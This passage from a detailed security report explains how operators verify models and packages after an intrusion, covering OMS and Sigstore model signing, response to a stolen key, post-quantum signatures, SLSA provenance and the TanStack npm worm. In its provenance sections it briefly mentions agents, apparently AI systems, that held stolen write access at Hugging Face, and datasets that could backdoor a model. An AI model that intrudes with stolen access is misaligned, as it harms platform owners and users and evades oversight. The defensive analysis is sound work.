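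Neither system would help much when a hub has to re-read its storage, because the main limit is likely to be how fast the data arrives. Sentry's digests also differ from the SHA-256 digests in the pointers, because Sentry hashes the weights as they are laid out in memory and combines the blocks in a tree. A hub could use Sentry's digests only if someone had recorded them before the intrusion. The method is more useful to people who run models, because they can check a model every time they load it and detect changes made on their own disks long after a clean download.

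### A clean repository and a running Space

In its July 16 statement, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public Spaces, but did not say whether this covered the running applications as well as their repositories. This matters because visitors use a program that the platform builds from the repository's files and starts with settings and data from outside the repository.

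Building a Space can bring in harmful code even if its repository is unchanged and every commit is signed or confirmed by its owner. If the Space's dependency list includes `litellm` without a version number, and the platform rebuilt the Space while the malicious version was on PyPI in March, the image would contain the password stealer. The same can happen if the Space is built from a container image whose tag somebody has moved. So the operator has to check the built image separately, or rebuild it from a reviewed commit with fixed versions of everything it installs. Many Spaces also download a model when they start, often from another repository's main branch, and that model needs checking too.

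An intruder can also change a Space through its settings, without making a commit. Owners store secrets there, such as keys for paid services, and the platform passes them to the program when it starts. Ordinary settings might include the address of the server that answers visitors' questions. An intruder who changed that address could collect everything visitors typed without changing the source code. The operator can check its logs for changed settings and ask the owner to confirm the current values. If the intruder may have read the secrets, the owner has to replace them.

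Some Spaces also keep files that survive a restart, which can include user uploads, a database or a model the Space fine-tuned. Hugging Face's Storage Buckets are meant for data that changes often and keep no version history, so there are no earlier commits to compare. The *Storage Buckets* documentation describes encryption and access controls, which help keep strangers out but would not reveal a change by someone with a valid token. To detect such a change, the owner needs a backup or a list of digests saved somewhere else. Rebuilding the image does not undo the change, because the new container will read the same altered files.

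In an earlier incident, disclosed on May 31, 2024, Hugging Face found unauthorized access to its Spaces platform and suspected that the intruder had reached some Spaces' secrets. It revoked the Hugging Face tokens among those secrets, emailed the affected users, and advised people to replace their keys and switch to tokens with narrower permissions. It also said it had moved Spaces secrets to a dedicated key management service.

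If the intruder in that incident only read the secrets, comparing Space repositories would have revealed nothing wrong. But a token stored in a Space may have write access to its owner's models and datasets. For those repositories, the exposure window starts when the intruder could first have read the token, even if the Space never changed.

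## Signing models, and replacing keys that may have been stolen

Almost nobody signs commits on Hugging Face, but a model's producer can sign the files directly. This signature doesn't depend on Git or a particular hub, so it still works after somebody copies the model to another site. It can supply the trusted reference that most model repositories lack, as long as the intruder didn't also get the signing key.

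### From a folder of files to one signature

The main format for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, introduced in June 2025. A free program called `model-signing` makes and checks the signatures. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how it works:

1. The program computes a digest of every file in the model's folder.
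2. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a separate file, `model.sig` by default.

The signature file also includes what a verifier needs, such as a certificate or the details of a log entry. Signing doesn't change the model's files, so the method works for any file format. The program can split very large files into pieces and list a digest for each, which lets it hash the pieces in parallel. Sigstore's *Releases*, the program's release notes, gives the default piece size as 1 GB.

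One signature over the whole list of digests prevents users from mixing files that don't belong together. Red Hat points out that they could do so if the producer signed each file separately. An intruder could then deliberately pair a model's new weights with an older version's tokenizer. Both files would have valid signatures, but the model might produce nonsense. CoSAI notes that someone who uses only one of several weight formats can still check just those files, because each file has its own digest in the list.

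OMS does not prevent an intruder from replacing the entire model with an earlier version that the producer also signed, because the old files match the old manifest and the old signature is genuine. Minisign, a small program for signing files, handles this problem by letting the publisher sign a short comment along with the file. A version number in the comment shows the user that the file is older than expected (Denis, 2026, *Minisign 2 is here*). OMS has a place for extra fields, but when Maruseac and colleagues launched the format, they said support for these fields was still to come. A user who needs a particular version should therefore save its signature file and compare it later.

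### Checking a three-file model

Suppose a producer signs a model that consists of `config.json`, `tokenizer.json` and `model.safetensors`. The manifest lists three digests, and the one for the weights is 2cf2…, as in the earlier examples. To verify the model, a user's software confirms that the expected signer signed the manifest, hashes the files on disk, and compares the results with the list. The outcome depends on what has happened to the folder since the signing:

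| What somebody did after the signing | What the verifier finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Three files with matching digests | Success |
| Changed the weights | 185f… where the manifest lists 2cf2… | Failure |
| Added `extra.py` | A file that the manifest does not list | Failure, unless the user has chosen to ignore unsigned files |
| Removed `config.json` | A listed file that is missing | Failure |
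| Changed the weights and edited the manifest to match | A signature that does not fit the manifest | Failure |

Red Hat tested this by deleting `config.json` from Granite 3.2, an IBM model. The program reported "Signature mismatch", although the signature was fine and the problem was the missing file. Since version 1.1.0, the program's error has also included the cause. Investigators need this detail because an altered weight file is much more alarming than a stray text file.

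Verification can fail even when nobody has tampered with the model. IBM tells Granite users to fetch the large files with Git LFS before verifying anything. A user who skips this step may have only the pointer files, which won't match the manifest.

The option to ignore unsigned files is convenient for people who keep notes or converted weights in the same folder, but it removes the protection against added files. If the software that loads a model looks for files by name, an added file can change what runs even though every signed file is unchanged. NVIDIA, which also signs instruction packages for AI agents in this format, recommends the strict setting for production releases unless there is a documented reason to allow added files.

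A signer can also leave files out of the signature. Newer versions of the program record these exclusions in the signature file and skip the same files during verification. IBM's instructions, for example, leave out the `.git` folder. An investigator should read the list of exclusions, since verification will still pass if an intruder has changed the files on it.

The program's first stable release had a more serious problem. When verification failed, the command could also print that it had passed and return the success code, so an automatic check would have accepted the model. Version 1.0.1 fixed this, and anyone who relied on version 1.0 should run the check again.

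### Keys, certificates and accounts

OMS lets the producer choose how to sign, and the choice matters most when something gets stolen:

| Method | What the producer has to protect | What the user has to know | What a thief can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored key | A private key, in a file or a hardware device | The matching public key | Sign until users stop trusting the key |
| Company certificate | A private key that the company's certificate authority has vouched for | The company's root certificate | Sign until the certificate expires, or until the company revokes it and users' software notices |
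| Sigstore | An account or a build workflow | The account's name and its login service | Sign until the owner shuts the thief out |

Keeping the key in a hardware device improves the first two methods, because an intruder may be able to use the key while connected to the device but can't copy it.

To sign with Sigstore, a person logs in or a build workflow presents its identity. The signing program then creates a new key pair and sends the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio returns a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the key to that identity. The program signs the manifest, records the signature in the Rekor log, and discards the private key.

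The certificate has nearly always expired by the time a user downloads the model, so the user's software needs evidence that the model was signed during the ten minutes the certificate was valid. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* lists two accepted kinds of evidence: an entry in Rekor, or a signed timestamp from a dedicated timestamping service.

Google recommends Sigstore as the default for models because the average developer would not want to manage keys and replace them after a theft. This is a good argument for small teams, but a weaker one for a large company, which may already have a well-guarded signing system. Sigstore also shifts some of the risk rather than removing it. Fulcio, which issues Sigstore's certificates, has a long-lived key, and a thief who got it could issue certificates in anyone's name. Users' software also needs a root of trust to recognize the real Fulcio. *Signing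 is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that five keyholders signed Sigstore's root of trust in 2021.

### Naming the expected signer

An intruder who replaces a model's weights can open an account, sign the altered files, and replace the original signature. The digests match, the signature is valid, and the log entry is real, so software that accepts any valid signature will accept the altered model.

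The software can reject a model signed by the wrong party only if the user has specified who the signer should be. For Granite, the verification command includes the identity `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` and the address of IBM's login service. The command needs both because a different login service might let a stranger register under the same email address.

The same problem occurs in other forms with keys and certificates. The signature file can include the signer's public key, so software that used that key would accept anyone's signature. With certificates, the published examples of the OMS command specify a root certificate but not the signer's name. If the root belongs to a public authority with thousands of customers, any of them with a suitable certificate might pass. A root that only the publisher's signing system uses is much safer.

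The expected identity must also come from a source the intruder couldn't have altered, which rules out the model's description page on the hub. IBM publishes the Granite identity on its own website. NVIDIA's users download a certificate from NVIDIA's own servers, which is normally fine, but after an intrusion at NVIDIA, a copy saved earlier would be better evidence than a fresh download.

### Who signs models

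NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. These models have a "Signed" badge on the website, and users can download each model's signature and check it themselves.

IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that changes may break it. Red Hat published its walkthrough in April 2025 on a blog about emerging technology and noted that such work is not part of its supported products. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a program that checks a model's signature before the cluster deploys it, much as the admission policies do for container images.

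It is less clear how far Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, has got with model signing. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) reported in July 2025 that Google was prototyping the format on Kaggle. OpenSSF later listed Kaggle among the hubs that had integrated the format, but the features it described were still those of a prototype. In the prototype, Kaggle signs each model automatically during upload.

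Automatic signing by the hub would greatly increase the number of signed models, but the hub would also sign anything an intruder uploaded with a stolen token. A package registry's signature has the same weakness.

Hugging Face does not seem to show or check OMS signatures. When Red Hat described the format in April 2025, it listed integration with Hugging Face as a future possibility. A producer can still upload a signature file like any other file, and users can check the signature on their own machines.

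CoSAI thinks hubs should verify signatures between upload and download, and could reject a model if its signature is invalid or files listed in its manifest are missing. It admits that this adds little for users, who should verify the signatures themselves anyway. The check could be more useful after an intrusion, because a hub with signatures for a large share of its models could recheck all of those models without asking their owners.

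CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity:

- **Basic artifact integrity.** A signature ties the model's contents to the identity of its creator.
- **Signature chaining and lineage.** Signatures also link a model to the models and other components it came from.
- **Structured attestations, provenance and policy.** Signed statements record how the producer made and tested the model, and software enforces rules based on them.

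The signatures from NVIDIA and IBM are at the first level, which is enough to detect altered files. At the second level, an operator that found one tampered model could follow the links to every signed model built from it.

### A key stolen on July 9

Suppose a company signs its models with a stored key, and an intruder copies that key on July 9. The company later finds three models with signatures from it. All three pass verification, because the thief's signatures are mathematically as good as the company's. The company therefore has to judge them by when somebody made them:

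| Model | Evidence of the signing time | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A | A log entry from July 3 | The signature still counts, because the thief did not have the key yet |
| B | A log entry from July 11 | The signature does not count, because either party could have made it |
| C | None that the company can trust | Undecided |

Model B may be genuine, since the company might have released a model that day. But only other evidence can show this, such as a build record from a system the intruder never reached.

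A date that the signer wrote in model C's signature file is not evidence of when the model was signed, because a thief signing on July 11 could write July 3. A copy of the signature from before the theft, such as one a customer downloaded on July 6 or one in an offline backup from that day, would prove that the thief did not make it.

Many signed models are probably in model C's position. According to Red Hat, a signature made through Sigstore comes with a log entry, but one made with a stored key or company certificate comes with only the public key or the certificates. A company that prefers its own keys should therefore get a trusted timestamp for each signature when signing, because a timestamp added after a key is stolen can't prove that the signature was made before the theft.

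The date of the theft is an estimate, like the start of any exposure window. If new evidence moved it to July 2, the signature on model A could no longer be trusted either.

### Flaws in the evidence of time

Several flaws in 2026 affected how software checks signing times. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Sigstore/Verify package* (2026) explains that, for one version of the signature format, Sigstore's JavaScript library could use a log time that no signature protected. A thief could therefore have made a signature from July 11 look like one from July 3. GitHub's *GHSA-XM5M-WGH2-RRG3* (2026) describes a flaw in timestamp checking that could make a program apply some of its rules to the wrong certificate. An attacker could get around those rules by adding a forged certificate.

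In November, Chainguard found a flaw that undermined the ten-minute limit. Sigstore accepted an unusual public key for which a single 64-byte signature is valid for every message. An attacker with one stolen login token could get a certificate for this key and, because of how Sigstore handled timestamps, keep signing new files indefinitely. This probably worked because the timestamp applies to the signature, which never changes for this key, so one timestamp from the first ten minutes fits every later file.

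Chainguard reported the flaw on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers fixed the Go, Rust and Python libraries the same day. Because of the flaw, revoking a stolen token might not have stopped the thief from signing. The table's rule would still have worked if the owner knew when the theft happened, because the timestamp could not be older than the stolen token. A user with unpatched software who did not know about the theft would have accepted the forgeries.

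An operator should update its verification software before it judges any signature by date, and note the version it used.

### Searching the log for signatures the owner did not make

When a thief signs as someone else through Sigstore, the log normally records the victim's identity. Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to watch the log for their own identity, and mentions a monitoring program in development that runs on GitHub.

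After a theft, the owner starts with a list of the signatures it knows it made. It then collects every log entry for its account, build workflow or public key since the start of the exposure window, and looks for entries that are not on the list. Some will be tests or forgotten releases, which the owner should confirm with build records.

An unexplained log entry shows that somebody signed something but doesn't include the model. The owner still has to find the files, perhaps by asking the hubs to look for the matching signature file, and warn users who may have downloaded them. It helps to keep every genuine signature file, because the owner matches these against the log.

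If a log search finds no unexpected signatures, that is fairly good evidence that a Sigstore account wasn't misused, provided users' software requires a log entry. It proves very little about a stored key, because a thief can sign on their own computer and never send anything to the log. A company that runs a private copy of Sigstore has to search that copy's log too.

The Cosign flaw from January could also have caused such a search to miss a forgery. GitHub (2026) lists versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 as fixed.

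### Revoking the key and signing again

Revocation means getting users' software to stop accepting the stolen key. A bare stored key can't be revoked centrally, so the owner has to tell every user to remove it, and some will never hear about it. With a company certificate, the certificate authority can publish a revocation notice, but this works only if the software checks for one. In NVIDIA's published instructions, the user checks a model against a downloaded certificate file, with no separate step for revocation.

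With Sigstore, there is no key to replace, because the signing key has already been discarded and its certificate has expired. The owner has to recover the account, end all its open sessions, and revoke its tokens. The thief's earlier signatures still carry the expected identity, so the owner can publish a list of log entries to reject, or move to a new identity and tell users the date from which to stop trusting the old one.

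Rejecting every signature made with a stolen key would also reject the genuine ones, including the signature on model A. It is better to set a cutoff date, as LiteLLM did for its images after the October attack, but software has to apply it correctly. Sigstore's Go library lets a user give a stored key a period of validity, which could end on July 8. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026), versions before 1.2.1 did not compare signing times with that period, so they would have accepted model B.

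Once the old key is out of use, the company can sign its models again, in this order:

1. Compare the files on the hub with a reference from before July 9. For model A, the manifest signed on July 3 will do.
2. Create a new key on a machine the intruder never controlled, or set up a new signing account.
3. Sign the files that passed the comparison, and keep the old signatures and log entries as evidence.
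4. Publish the new key or identity in several places, including at least one that the intruder could not have edited.

The company has to compare each model with a good reference before signing it. If it signs whatever is on the hub, an altered model will get a genuine signature from a trusted key and pass later signature checks. If nobody can find a good reference for model C, the company should leave it unsigned and say why.

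An impostor could also announce a new key, so users should confirm the announcement through a second channel before they change which keys their software accepts.

### Signatures that weaken with age

A signature can also become unreliable even if no key is stolen, because someone may find a way to forge it. Software can stay in use for decades, and Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) gives the example of a container image in service for 20 years whose signature may become untrustworthy within 10.

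The problem became more urgent on December 5, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update to the same algorithm can't repair them. The companies say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027.

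The statement does not name the affected algorithms or say whether they are used for signatures, encryption or both. It also leaves out the methods and the exact dates of discovery. A company that signs models therefore can't tell from it whether its signatures are at risk. Most model signatures rely on three older algorithms, ECDSA, Ed25519 and RSA, which Sigstore (2026) also lists for its shared code library. Denis, who wrote Minisign, said the day before the statement that he had no idea whether a practical attack on Ed25519 existed, but he released a post-quantum version of Minisign anyway.

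Anyone who could work out a private key from its public key could sign as its owner without breaking into anything. The July 9 method would then be difficult to apply, because there would be no theft whose date could be established. Trusted timestamps would also be less reliable, because the services that issue them sign with similar algorithms.

Other evidence should survive. Sigstore notes that its log is a Merkle tree, which depends on hash functions rather than signatures. An old root digest, saved somewhere safe, would still prove which entries existed at that time.

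Ordinary file digests are probably sound as well. SLH-DSA, one of the NIST post-quantum standards, is built from hash functions, and Denis notes that it allows only the SHAKE family and the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256. If the new findings made it practical to swap a model for another file with the same SHA-256 digest, they would very likely damage SLH-DSA too, and the two companies say the findings do not. This is an inference from a short statement, but it supports saving lists of digests now, while the signatures on them are still credible.

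### Post-quantum support in signing tools

Most of Sigstore's software used to hard-code a single signing combination, ECDSA with SHA-256. Trail of Bits helped make the algorithm configurable and built trial versions of two post-quantum algorithms, including ML-DSA, another NIST standard. Sigstore (2025) chose ML-DSA over SLH-DSA for its first experiments because ML-DSA signatures are smaller. It planned to let users try the algorithm with their own software before changing the public services.

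Conner (2026), in *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*, a conference talk from Red Hat, demonstrated three ways to upgrade those services:

| Approach | What gets a post-quantum signature | Size of a complete signature file |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore today | Nothing | About 6.5 KB |
| Second signature on the log | The log only | About 16.9 KB |
| Second signature in each certificate, with the upgraded log | Certificates and the log | About 43.6 KB |
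| One signature for a batch of certificates, with the upgraded log | Certificates and the log | About 15.1 KB |

These increases hardly matter to someone downloading a model of many gigabytes, but they matter for a public log with a very large number of entries. The batch method is the most efficient but also the most disruptive, because every client program would have to change. When Conner gave the talk in the spring, neither the approach nor the timetable had been decided.

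In all three, the signature on the artifact itself still uses an older algorithm unless the signer also changes keys. In a GitHub proposal, Hayden-IO explains that upgrading the log first could still be worthwhile, because a forger who recovers a signing key would have to record each forged signature in the log, where the owner could discover it.

A newer option for company certificates is a standard that combines ML-DSA with an older algorithm in one key and one signature, so that a forger has to break both (Ishikiriyama, *Two Signatures, One Certificate*, 2026). This is a sensible precaution because new algorithms can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack found in July that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

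Denis cautiously chose SLH-DSA for Minisign 2, released on December 4. The scheme is slow, but it relies on well-understood hash functions and its public keys are only 32 bytes. He would have preferred FAEST, a newer scheme, but NIST has not finished standardizing it, and a late change to the standard would have left Minisign with a nonstandard signature format.

The release notes for `model-signing` up to version 1.1.1 list no post-quantum signing method. Until the program adds one, a producer could sign the `model.sig` file with Minisign 2. That file contains the manifest, so the extra signature would cover the digest of every file in the model. Users would have to check it separately. The files of models already published need the same comparison with an older reference as after a key theft, because the new signature can't reveal changes made before signing.

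## Checking build provenance, and why it passed malicious packages in May 2026

Build provenance lets users compare an artifact's origin with the project's normal practice. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package versions on npm with valid provenance, and every detail that users normally check was correct. If an intruder has reached an operator's build system, the operator's own provenance may not help either.

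### What provenance contains and how a verifier checks it

SLSA's provenance format has fields for the artifact's digest, the inputs to the build, and the details of the run. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, an analysis from StepSecurity, reproduces much of the record for one of the malicious packages. The package came from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. The table compares its record with a sensible policy:

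| Field | Value for the malicious package | What the policy expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact digest | Digest of the malicious file | Digest of the file the user downloaded | Match |
| Source repository | `TanStack/router` | The project's official repository | Match |
| Branch | `main` | `main` | Match |
| Workflow | `release.yml` | The project's release workflow | Match |
| Builder | GitHub's hosted build machines | The same | Match |
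| Run number | 25691781302 | Usually nothing | Not compared |

The format can also record the exact commit. Users rarely know in advance which commit to expect, but they can require one from the main branch. This package would have passed that check too, because a legitimate push to `main` had started the run.

Before comparing these fields, the verifier's software checks that a builder the user already trusts signed the record. SLSA also recommends rejecting records with unfamiliar build parameters, because an attacker could use an extra parameter to change what the build does.

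The expected values need as much protection as any other trusted reference. Some software records them from the first version it checks, so if that version dates from the exposure window, the software could record the intruder's values. The project can publish the expected values instead, but then an intruder who can edit them can make a bad package pass. SLSA suggests requiring two people to approve such edits.

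### Build levels and source levels

Two records with the same fields can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how well the build system protects itself. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels of protection for builds, plus a Level 0 with no requirements. Version 1.2 of the specification added the Source Track, which grades how a project manages its source code:

| Level | Build Track | Source Track |
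|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, but is easy to forge | The project uses version control |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | The source platform preserves each branch's history and records how each change came about |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets away from them | The source platform continuously enforces the project's own rules on chosen branches and tags |
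| 4 | Not defined | Two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch |

Build Level 2 mainly protects against tampering after the build, and Level 3 against tampering during it. At Level 2, the platform needs some defense against a project altering its own provenance, but the specification sets no minimum strength for that defense. At Level 3, a build must not be able to read the signing key, affect another build, or put false entries into a cache that another build uses. A cache stores files, such as downloaded libraries, that builds reuse to save time. To meet the specification's test for a safe cache, a build's output should be the same with or without it.

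The provenance format has no field for the level. Each user's software keeps a list of trusted builders and the highest level it accepts for each, so one user may trust a builder up to Level 3 while another trusts it only up to Level 2.

The Source Track could have helped with the October attack on LiteLLM, in which the attackers switched off a protection on the release repository before pushing their change. Under it, a lapse in a protection interrupts that protection's record, which has to restart from a later change. A policy that required the protection could have rejected a build from the attackers' commit. But the track doesn't cover changes made before a project adopted it.

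### How the attackers got valid provenance

The attack on TanStack began on May 10, when the attacker copied one of its repositories to another account and opened a pull request to the original. A TanStack workflow named for checking code size ran the proposed code with the project's own permissions before any maintainer accepted it. That code put altered files into the project's shared cache.

On May 11, maintainers merged unrelated changes, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered files from the cache, so the attacker's code ran inside the release job. The code took the short-lived token that identifies the job for trusted publishing and used it to upload packages directly to npm.

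According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), each of 42 packages received two malicious versions between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. The attackers had not changed the release workflow itself. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), a summary of TanStack's postmortem, adds that they had not stolen any npm tokens.

Kurmi found that the malware could also write provenance records and use the stolen identity to get them signed through Sigstore. According to SLSA, the records for the TanStack packages correctly named the builder, repository and workflow. Still, when malware may have written a record, an investigator should check its details against the signing certificate and the build platform's logs.

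The malware was a worm that spread itself by using credentials from infected machines to publish altered versions of other packages. VentureBeat cites a count of 172 packages and 403 malicious versions on npm and PyPI within 48 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that the security company Wiz attributed the campaign with high confidence to TeamPCP, a group Wiz also links to the Trivy compromise.

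Mistral AI, a French developer of language models that publishes code libraries for using them, was among the victims. Mistral (2026) traced the infection to a developer's device and found no effect on its infrastructure. Its infected npm packages were available for about three hours, but the malware in them did not work because it depended on a missing file. The PyPI package `mistralai` 2.4.6 was more dangerous because it ran malicious code when a Linux program loaded it. VentureBeat reports that the package downloaded more malware disguised as Hugging Face's Transformers library.

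### Did the attack defeat Level 3?

Kurmi wrote that the packages had valid Level 3 provenance and called the worm the first documented on npm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations. VentureBeat repeated the Level 3 description and noted that provenance had flagged none of the 84 versions, while a scanner from the security company Socket flagged them all within six minutes of publication.

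SLSA disputes the level, saying that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 and that GitHub's shared cache broke the isolation rules for Level 3. On a Level 3 platform, code from the pull request could not have put false files into a cache that the release job used. Projects can reach Level 3 on GitHub by running their builds through a shared workflow instead of writing their own, but users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

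The SLSA project has the stronger argument about the definition. Its specification explicitly forbids one build from poisoning another's cache, and this attack depended on such poisoning. The project has an interest in defending its own levels, but anyone can check that rule in the published text.

That doesn't make provenance much more useful to someone installing the package. The record looked the same as one for a genuine TanStack release, and SLSA concedes that no policy applied to the attestation could have revealed the problem. A policy requiring Level 3 might have rejected the malicious packages, but it would also have rejected TanStack's genuine releases, so it would have worked only if TanStack had already moved to a stronger builder.

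Level 3 also leaves some attack routes open. TanStack had mistakenly configured a workflow to run a stranger's code with the project's permissions, and the build levels do not assess that configuration. An attacker could use the same kind of mistake to steal a stored publishing password. The levels do not prevent a project from choosing a risky build either. If its release job downloads files from a storage folder that other jobs can write to, an attacker could presumably poison that folder in much the same way.

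### Which checks would have caught the packages

By contrast, the attackers who compromised Mistral's PyPI package skipped the release workflow. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) confirms that version 2.4.6 had no tag, commit or workflow run in the project's repository.

| Check | TanStack packages | `mistralai` 2.4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the expected builder and workflow produce it? | Yes | No |
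| Is there a matching run of the release workflow? | Yes | No |
| Did that run succeed? | No | There was no run |
| Do the contents match the project's source? | No | No |

An expected-builder rule is still worth having, even though it would have passed the TanStack packages, because it catches an attacker who has a publishing password but no access to the build system.

Both workflow runs that produced malicious packages ended in failure, which was TanStack's best automatic warning. The workflow runs tests before it publishes. The tests failed, so the workflow skipped its publishing step, but the malware had a token and published anyway. SLSA notes that ordinary verification software does not check a run's outcome, and suggests an alert whenever a package appears from a failed run.

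SLSA estimates that such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. InfoQ reports that outside researchers detected the attack within about 20 minutes, so most of that saving would have to come from removing the packages faster. TanStack had no internal alert and learned of the attack from these researchers. The alert also depends on the attackers' malware having accidentally broken the tests, because the run would otherwise have looked successful.

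Checking a package's contents can catch malicious code that a provenance check misses. Kurmi compared a clean version of one package with a malicious one and found that the number of files had risen from 101 to 124 and the download had grown from 190 KB to 905 KB. The malicious version also had a new 2.3 MB file at the top level, although the package's settings allowed only the `dist` and `src` folders. A simple rule against unexpected files or sudden growth would have stopped it. A small edit to an existing file would be much harder to find this way, and catching it would require comparing the package with its source or rebuilding it.

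Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, told VentureBeat that the real problem was that the publishing permission was too broad. Kennedy thinks npm should accept tokens only from a specific workflow on a specific branch, which takes one line of configuration. This is good advice, but it would not have stopped the attack, because the malicious code was already running in the correct workflow on the correct branch. VentureBeat makes the same point in its list of recommended controls.

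VentureBeat also recommends that only a separate publishing job be able to request the token, and that this job start clean and use no shared cache. This would have made the token much harder to steal, but the clean job could still publish altered files if an earlier job built the package using a poisoned cache.

### When the intruder reached the build system

After an intrusion, provenance is still useful for sorting artifacts. Those with missing or unexpected provenance are the ones to investigate first. Valid provenance from before the exposure window is good evidence that an artifact is clean. But if the intruder could have reached the build system, valid provenance from inside the window shows at most which build ran, and the output may still be malicious.

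For each artifact built during the window, the operator can look up the run number in the build platform's logs and answer these questions:

- Did the run succeed, and did its publishing step actually run?
- Did the artifact appear at the time of that step?
- What did the run load from a cache or from an earlier run?
- Do the contents match the source, or the output of a rebuild on clean machines?

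The question about caches is the hardest to answer. SLSA's format does not directly record what a build exchanges with the platform's cache, so even an accurate and complete TanStack record might not have listed the poisoned files. According to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*, GitHub documents an audit log event for deleting a cache but none for saving one, so the operator may have to search the logs of individual runs.

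Because of the cache, TanStack's exposure window opened on May 10, when the proposed code first ran, a day before the first malicious package came out. Closing the pull request did not remove the altered cache, so an operator should save a copy of every cache as evidence and delete the originals before building again. TanStack deleted its caches, and heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that it then turned caching off.

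After the TanStack attack, the clean source history that Hugging Face reported in July cannot rule out a poisoned cache. As far as the published accounts show, TanStack's main branch and release workflow also had a clean history on May 11. There is no public sign that the agents poisoned a cache at Hugging Face.

GitHub has since made this route harder to use. On June 18, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard download step that by default refuses to fetch code from an outsider's pull request into a workflow with the project's permissions. This protection does not cover some kinds of workflow, or code that a workflow fetches by other means. On June 26, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that workflows outsiders can start may no longer write to the main branch's cache.

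Workflows triggered by a push can still write to that cache, so an intruder who has stolen write access to a repository, as the July agents had, might still be able to poison it. The change also does not seem to fully meet the Level 3 rule, because one trusted build can still leave files for another.

The worm also complicates the usual order of work after an intrusion. Wiz found that on developers' machines, the worm checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and could try to erase the user's files if someone had revoked it. It is therefore safer to disconnect a machine that may be infected and copy its disk before revoking the tokens.

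Companies that installed the malicious packages may have to check their own source code as well. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the attack on the company was limited to its GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems. Grafana Labs gave Mandiant access to its logs for an independent audit.

### Provenance for a trained model

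SLSA's format could also describe how a producer trained a model, since it allows any kind of process with stated inputs and outputs. But a training record would need much more than a typical package record:

| Part of the record | For a package | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Digest of the package file | Digests of the weights, configuration and tokenizer files |
| Source | Commit of the program | Commit of the training code, with all settings and random seeds |
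| Other inputs | Libraries and build tools | The same, plus every dataset, any base model, and any model that generated or scored training data |
| Run | Builder and run number | The machines, every restart, and the saved state from which each restart continued |

Data is the largest gap. Even at Level 3, SLSA requires only a best effort at listing the artifacts a build depends on. A model's record could therefore omit the dataset that gave it a backdoor, which is more serious than a package's record omitting a minor tool. The record also needs a digest of the data as the training program read it, because someone could have changed the files after the producer filtered them. Sentry's method for hashing datasets could supply this digest, but the record would have to include the order of the samples separately.

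Restarts pose a problem similar to the poisoned cache. A long training run regularly saves its state in files called checkpoints, and continues from the latest one after a hardware failure. Anyone who can overwrite a checkpoint could change the model without touching the code or data. A training record would therefore have to list each checkpoint as an input, with its own digest.

Current proposals, including CoSAI's provenance template and its highest maturity level, cover parts of this. SLSA is drafting a Build Environment track to help detect tampering with the machines that run builds, which would also matter for training clusters.

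Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh (2026), in *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI*, propose a "verifiable root of trust" for language models that combines signed attestations with automatic policies and checks while the model runs. It is meant to detect threats including altered weights and malicious adapters (small files that modify a model). The risk index is a separate tool for judging whether a system is ready to deploy, and it cannot show whether a model was trained on the data its producer named.

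A producer without a full training record can still save each checkpoint's digest outside the training cluster as soon as the checkpoint is written. After an intrusion, the producer can find the last checkpoint from before the exposure window that still matches its digest, check the code and data, and resume training from that checkpoint.

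## Rebuilding artifacts from their sources

The attack on TanStack showed that a malicious package can have a valid signature and accurate provenance. Someone has to rebuild a published file on separate machines and compare the result with the original to find out whether the file follows from its source. In its analysis of TanStack, SLSA notes that independent rebuilders would not have shared the project's poisoned cache, so a clean rebuild would not have matched the malicious package.

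Rebuilding is most useful for artifacts from the exposure window. In the earlier example, the image `server:2.5` matched its build record, but both were created during the window. If the company rebuilds the image from a reviewed commit on clean machines and gets the same digest, it can rule out tampering that affected only the original build.

### How to rebuild and compare

Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, gives the usual definition. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a copy that is identical bit for bit. The check has four steps:

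1. Fix the inputs: the exact commit, the build instructions, and the version of every library and build tool.
2. Build the artifact on machines the intruder never reached, without any old caches.
3. Compare its digest with that of the published file.
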